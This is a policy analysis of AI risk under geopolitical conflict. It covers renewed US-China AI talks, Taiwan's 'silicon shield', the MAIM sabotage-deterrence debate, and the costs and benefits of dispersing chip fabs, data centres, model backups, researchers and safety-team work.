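The United States and China held one official dialogue on AI, in May 2024, and no others for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). War did not cause the gap. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weak points, so the case for them did not depend on goodwill.

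In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first under Trump. After the Washington summit that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

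Bessent then said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models and to create a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried his remarks on 11 November). If that happens, it will matter more for safety work than any other part of the talks, because testers in both countries could compare results. It is unclear whether the line was working by early December.

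Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military actions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). At the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

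The talks have continued despite some friction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, but the meeting still went ahead. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding.

A crisis over Taiwan would test the AI talks between the US and China far more severely. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks with the US and suspended talks on climate change. A blockade would be a much more serious dispute than a visit, and it seems likely that it would end the AI talks too, at a time when each side had the most reason to misread an AI failure as an attack.

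The contacts are also new and depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, called the improvement in relations a "fragile rapprochement". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the attention to working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the stability last.

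In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the US and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. As of early December, the two governments have had a few months to form one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

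## Would spreading people, fabs and data centres out reduce the risk?

Talks between governments might make a war less likely. Developers and governments can also prepare for one by keeping people, chips and data in more than one place.

Some measures are cheap and worth taking almost anywhere, such as storing copies of code abroad and training a second person for each critical job. Splitting data centres among distant sites would greatly reduce the worst losses. Building fabs outside Taiwan could nearly halve the delay from a year-long blockade, but it could also make war more or less likely, and analysts disagree about which. Moving researchers out of California would probably cost more than it saved.

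### Taiwan's silicon shield

The chance of a disruption may depend on how much a place holds, but the exposure formula treats that chance as fixed. An enemy might be either more careful with or more interested in an island that makes 90% of the world's advanced chips.

The news site Asia Times traces the term "silicon shield" to a 2000 article by the journalist Craig Addison. Addison argued that the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its supply of technology, as it had driven Iraqi forces out of oil-rich Kuwait in 1991. In a later version of the argument, China holds back because its own economy needs Taiwanese chips. A large chip industry in Arizona would give the United States less reason to defend Taiwan, but it wouldn't change China's reasons for restraint as long as China kept buying Taiwanese chips.

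Some analysts doubt that chips matter much to Beijing's interest in Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China wanted Taiwan long before it made semiconductors, and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. On this view, if China decided to attack, it would already have accepted the economic cost.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, agree that politics comes first but think AI has added a new motive. American export controls have cut China off from the best Taiwanese chips, so it has less to lose if the fabs stop, while the American lead in AI depends on them. If Chinese leaders came to believe the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, an attack could serve their political aims and also undermine that lead. Powers-Riggs and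 Bresnick admit that it is unclear whether Chinese leaders believe this.

In about a third of the most recent AI war games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and seized TSMC's fabs. People playing a game about AI probably care more about compute than a real government does, so these results are poor evidence of how likely an attack is.

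*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) offers the most systematic evidence on the other side. It compared international crises to see which combinations of conditions went with escalation, and included a case study of semiconductors. It found that complex supply chains, in which many countries contribute parts that others cannot replace, generally discourage war, and warned that bringing production home could make war more likely.

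Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that TSMC's network of foreign suppliers protects Taiwan more than TSMC itself does. An invader can capture an oil field and pump the oil, as Japan did in Indonesia in the Second World War, but it cannot capture a working chip industry, because the fabs need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. If TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they say, China would have more reason to invade.

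This works well against an invader who wants to run the fabs. It is much weaker against the motive Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe, because if China wanted only to deny chips to the United States, an idle fab would achieve that. Past crises are little help here, because no two great powers have competed over AI chips on today's scale.

### Sabotage as deterrence

AI projects could also become targets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend a proposal that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made that year with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The three expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival alone develop superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The state might start by secretly degrading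 training runs or launching cyberattacks, and could go as far as bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to race ahead. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Critics doubt both conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which an attack would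 be justified.

Even a credible threat of sabotage might fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) noted in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They do name a threshold, the point at which AI systems do AI research without human involvement, but they think a vague threshold can also deter. For example, American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

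They are probably right that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone endorses it. But the threshold has become harder to defend since they wrote, because Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of its research work has risen steeply within months. If AI's share keeps rising like this, fully automated research will have no clear starting month, and a rival's intelligence service would have to guess when it began.

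Protecting data centres could reduce the risk or increase it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat to them, and that this would be dangerously unstable. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening AI projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

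Mazarr recommends almost the reverse, which is to disperse, conceal and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody can hope to win by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), written for a nuclear standoff, shows why this might work. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

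V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where I is the cost of trying, D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and π is the chance that it succeeds. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If a rival's AI work sits on a few campuses and a strike has a 90% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 12. If the rival spreads the work out and the chance falls to 10%, the prize must be worth more than 910.

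The same paper argues that a race to build AI as capable as people lacks this brake, because the winner would dominate everyone else and nobody could retaliate. But retaliation is possible while both sides are still building, and dispersal lowers the chance that a bombing campaign works. Dispersal does little against hackers, because the same software runs at every site. Mazarr's advice to conceal sites is more doubtful, because a state that hides its data centres makes it harder for rivals to believe the promises of restraint that Mazarr also recommends.

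### Copies of code and data

The loss of data from Amazon's Gulf sites is a strong argument for keeping copies abroad. Code, test results and research notes take up little space, so storing them in a second country costs almost nothing compared with redoing the work.

Copies of a developer's best model are different because a thief could use them. Suppose each site that holds the model has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed and a 1% chance each year of having its copy stolen, and that these events are independent.

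| Sites holding the model | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0% |

The second copy removes nearly all the risk of loss, while a third adds as much risk of theft as the second did and almost no further protection. A developer can reduce the risk of theft by encrypting the backup and keeping the key somewhere else. If the same enemy can reach all the sites, their risks of loss are no longer independent, as happened in the UAE.

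### People who can move, and people who can fill in

A relocation plan for a research centre mostly means arranging in advance visas for staff and their families, places to live and work, and remote access that managers have tested. Ukrainian software companies made this kind of move within weeks. If moving one household cost $20,000, relocating 50 employees and their households would cost $1 million. A frontier developer could afford several false alarms at that price, but a small non-profit could not.

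A plan to move staff abroad is useless once their government closes the border to them, as Ukraine's did. Moving them earlier means acting on uncertain evidence, and they may refuse to go.

Backup specialists reduce the risk even when nobody can leave. If two engineers in Israel are the only people who understand part of a chip, and each has a 25% chance of being away at a critical time, the chance that both are away is about 6% if their absences are unrelated, and higher in a mass call-up, which takes many people at once. Adding a third engineer in California who is unavailable 2% of the time lowers the chance that all three are away to about one in 800, if their absences are unrelated. This requires one more salary, or a few weeks of an existing engineer's time, and could prevent a delay that holds up a whole product.

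Exemption from call-up has a similar effect, but only the state can grant it. A developer might need far fewer exemptions than Ukraine allows its critical employers, because most of the delay comes from losing a handful of people. Armies want those people too, especially engineers who know about drones or hacking, and other families may resent exemptions for technology workers. A five-person research group would also struggle to persuade a ministry that it was critical.

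### Stocks of chips and materials

Finished AI chips are poorly suited to stockpiling. Based on Epoch AI's figures for rent and electricity, leaving 100,000 H100s idle would forgo about $1.4 billion a year in income. The reserve would also protect a developer less over time. If the developer's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a reserve equal to 10% of its compute today would equal only 3% in a year. It makes more sense to run every chip and decide beforehand which work to stop in an emergency.

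Stockpiling materials is more promising. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that China's exports to Taiwan of germanium, a metal used in some semiconductors, fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. China supplies nearly all the world's germanium and gallium. A fab can stockpile these metals with little loss because they don't become obsolete. Helium is harder to store because it escapes, and Qatar had to halt helium production during the Iran war.

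A stock gives buyers time to find another supplier, but finding one can take much longer than any stock would last. Japan has been working for 15 years to build a supply of rare earths, another group of metals, that doesn't depend on China.

Fuel is probably the most valuable thing for Taiwan to store. Cancian's team calculated that two extra weeks of fuel, with strict rationing, would keep the fabs running at least three weeks longer in a blockade. The extra fuel would help AI developers more than a stockpile of accelerators, and it would also keep Taiwan's hospitals running.

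### Splitting and hardening data centres

Dividing compute among more sites doesn't make attacks on it rarer. Suppose a developer has half its compute on one campus, which has a 2% chance of being destroyed each year. If it splits that half among five campuses, each with the same 2% chance, it still loses an average of 1% of its compute a year, but the chance of losing at least one campus rises to almost 10%.

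Each loss would be less severe, though. By the calculation used earlier for a strike on a training campus, losing half its compute would set the developer back about seven months, while losing a tenth would set it back about one. The average setback therefore falls by roughly a quarter, and a seven-month setback becomes extremely unlikely, provided that one enemy cannot reach all five sites. Spreading out requires extra staff and duplicated equipment, and it slows communication between sites for the largest training runs.

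Hardening protects a site without moving it. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), measures like those under discussion in the UAE are costly and may be unreliable against repeated swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to build underground.

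In an invented example, a $30 billion campus with a 2% chance of being destroyed each year has about a 10% chance of being destroyed over five years, so its expected loss is about $3 billion. Hardening that halved the risk would be worth about $1.5 billion, or 5% of the cost of the campus. That much could be worth spending in the Gulf, but it would be hard to justify in Tennessee, where the risk of an attack is much lower.

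Commercial pressure works against choosing safer sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centres and found that how quickly a site gets electricity matters more to returns than energy prices or tax breaks. So a company is likely to accept some danger to start earlier.

### Which work belongs in which country

The Brookings paper, published in August 2026, examines which assets and kinds of computing work can go in which countries, and under what conditions. It is the first of a series, and Brookings planned to develop a framework for these decisions over the following nine months. Google's philanthropic arm funds the project, which is relevant because Google builds data centres abroad.

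Brookings lists four dangers of building abroad. Spies or insiders could steal models or tamper with them. The host government could use its own laws to demand data or change how a site operates. It could also gain leverage over the United States if too much American AI came to depend on its sites. Finally, an enemy could attack the buildings, and no agreement with the host government can rule that out.

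These dangers don't affect all computing work equally. Companies want to answer users' questions from nearby because distance adds delay, but training can happen almost anywhere. Brookings considers the risks greatest for work on frontier models, which includes running models for research as well as training them. The last column below is an inference from Brookings's four dangers, since it had not yet assigned work to countries.

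| Work | Needs to be near users? | Main danger abroad | Suitable location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving older or smaller models | Yes | Interrupted service | Many countries, with customer data copied elsewhere |
| Serving the best models | Yes | Theft of the model | Countries with strong security and close ties |
| Training and research | No | Theft, or months of lost compute | At home, or in a few close allies, away from likely fighting |
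| Backups | No | Theft | A distant ally, encrypted |

The table separates older models from the best ones because a site has to hold a copy of a model to serve it. Brookings focuses on development work, but a thief could still steal a frontier model from a data centre that only serves it to users.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and put the share operated by American companies at 48%. Those sites could be subject to American law as well as local law, so a developer that moves work to one of them to escape political trouble at home, as Anthropic might have wanted to in early 2026, could have to answer to two governments.

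### Fabs in the United States, Japan and Europe

Building new fabs is the most expensive way to spread out. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, according to the Stimson Center, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan's government has called such a shift impossible.

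Spreading chip production beyond Taiwan will probably be slower than Washington hopes. The Stimson Center points out that Taiwan has more than 300 companies close to one another, covering every stage of chipmaking from design to testing, and that this is hard to reproduce. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that factory permits might limit what Taiwanese companies can build in the United States (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Arizona still cannot package the AI processors made there. TSMC designed its first fabs in Japan and Germany for older kinds of chip, such as those in cars, so they would do little for AI in a crisis.

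If plants outside Taiwan could make and package 40% of the world's AI chips, a year-long blockade would remove 60% of new supply instead of 90%. By the earlier calculation, that would leave compute five or six months behind at the end of the year instead of about ten. But every step, including packaging, has to be possible outside Taiwan. A complete supply chain that produced 10% of the world's accelerators would help more in a blockade than fabs that could make 40% of the processors but package none.

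Spreading fabs out could also weaken the shield and make a blockade more likely. Cutting the share at risk from 90% to 60% reduces exposure by a third, so the chance of a blockade would have to rise by half, say from 2% to 3% a year, to cancel the benefit for AI. If the Council on Foreign Relations is right about Beijing's priorities, that seems a large increase for a change in trade patterns to cause. But AI chips are a small part of what a war would destroy. Bloomberg estimates that a war involving the United States would cost $10 trillion, so raising the annual chance of one by one percentage point has an expected cost of $100 billion a year, before counting the dead. Even a much smaller increase could outweigh any gain to AI developers.

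Analysts disagree about whether moving chip production out of Taiwan would make war more or less likely. Brazil and Brazil (2026), in *Star Hostage*, think that if TSMC lost its dominance, Taiwan's "silicon shield" would weaken and American support for the island might too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think plants abroad would eventually remove one reason for China to attack, but would give it a reason to act before the plants were ready, and they did not expect them to be ready before 2030. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that TSMC's investment in the United States will draw the country into a war by giving it a larger stake in the company.

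The Stimson Center reports that Washington's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. Glenn Tiffert of the Hoover Institution was more favourable to dispersal in the Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026), urging Taiwan to expand chip production with trusted partners abroad and leave more resources for its other industries.

Building a modest but complete supply chain outside Taiwan looks worthwhile, but moving most of the industry does not. A modest chain would shorten the worst delays while leaving most of Taiwan's importance intact. It would also be ready sooner than a larger move, which would shorten the period that worries Powers-Riggs and Bresnick.

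### Why researchers stay together

Dispersing researchers, unlike copying files, can make recruitment harder. Good scientists attract others, as German universities found after 1933, so a developer that split its best people among five cities might make all five less attractive to recruits. Nobody has measured this effect for AI laboratories, but it need not be large to outweigh the benefit of dispersal.

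In the invented example from the start, City A can expect to lose 0.5% of its output a year to disruption. If dispersing its researchers made them even 1% less productive, the city would lose twice as much output as it expects to lose to disruption. City B can expect to lose 5%, so a second site could be worthwhile even if it reduced productivity by 2% or 3%. San Francisco is more like City A, and Tel Aviv in recent years has been more like City B.

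New offices also give thieves and foreign governments more ways to gain access. Brazil and Brazil traced staff moving between TSMC's operations in China and several Chinese companies under sanctions. They see this as a risk to TSMC's technical lead, and a laboratory can also lose its methods when staff change jobs. A developer worried about war is therefore better off giving an existing second office enough knowledge to take over than opening many small ones.

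### Cheap protection for safety teams

Most safety groups are too small to open second offices, and few would get exemptions from call-up. They can still store their code, test questions and results in another country, which protects against bombing, seizure and accounts being cut off by sanctions. The test questions need to be stored securely, because a developer that obtained them could train a model to pass the tests.

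Small groups gain most from having somebody who can fill in. Suppose writing down a method and watching a colleague run it takes each person two days a year, a little under 1% of their working time. If there is a 10% chance each year that a key person is away for two months and the group's main work stops, the expected loss is 10% of a sixth of a year, or about 1.7% of the year's work. The precaution saves more time than it takes even if it prevents only a little over half of that loss.

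Evaluators such as Irregular and METR could also agree to cover for each other. If one lost staff to a call-up in the weeks before a release, the other could run the most important tests. Before any call-up, they would have to share methods and the developer would have to approve both for access.

It is harder to stop a developer in a hurry from skipping tests or withdrawing outside testers' access. A contract signed before any crisis can set how much compute those testers get and how much notice they receive of a release. If safety work uses 5% of a developer's compute, guaranteeing it would take little compute from other work, even in a shortage. The contract would not bind a government that took over the laboratory, but managers would find it harder to drop a test without outsiders knowing.
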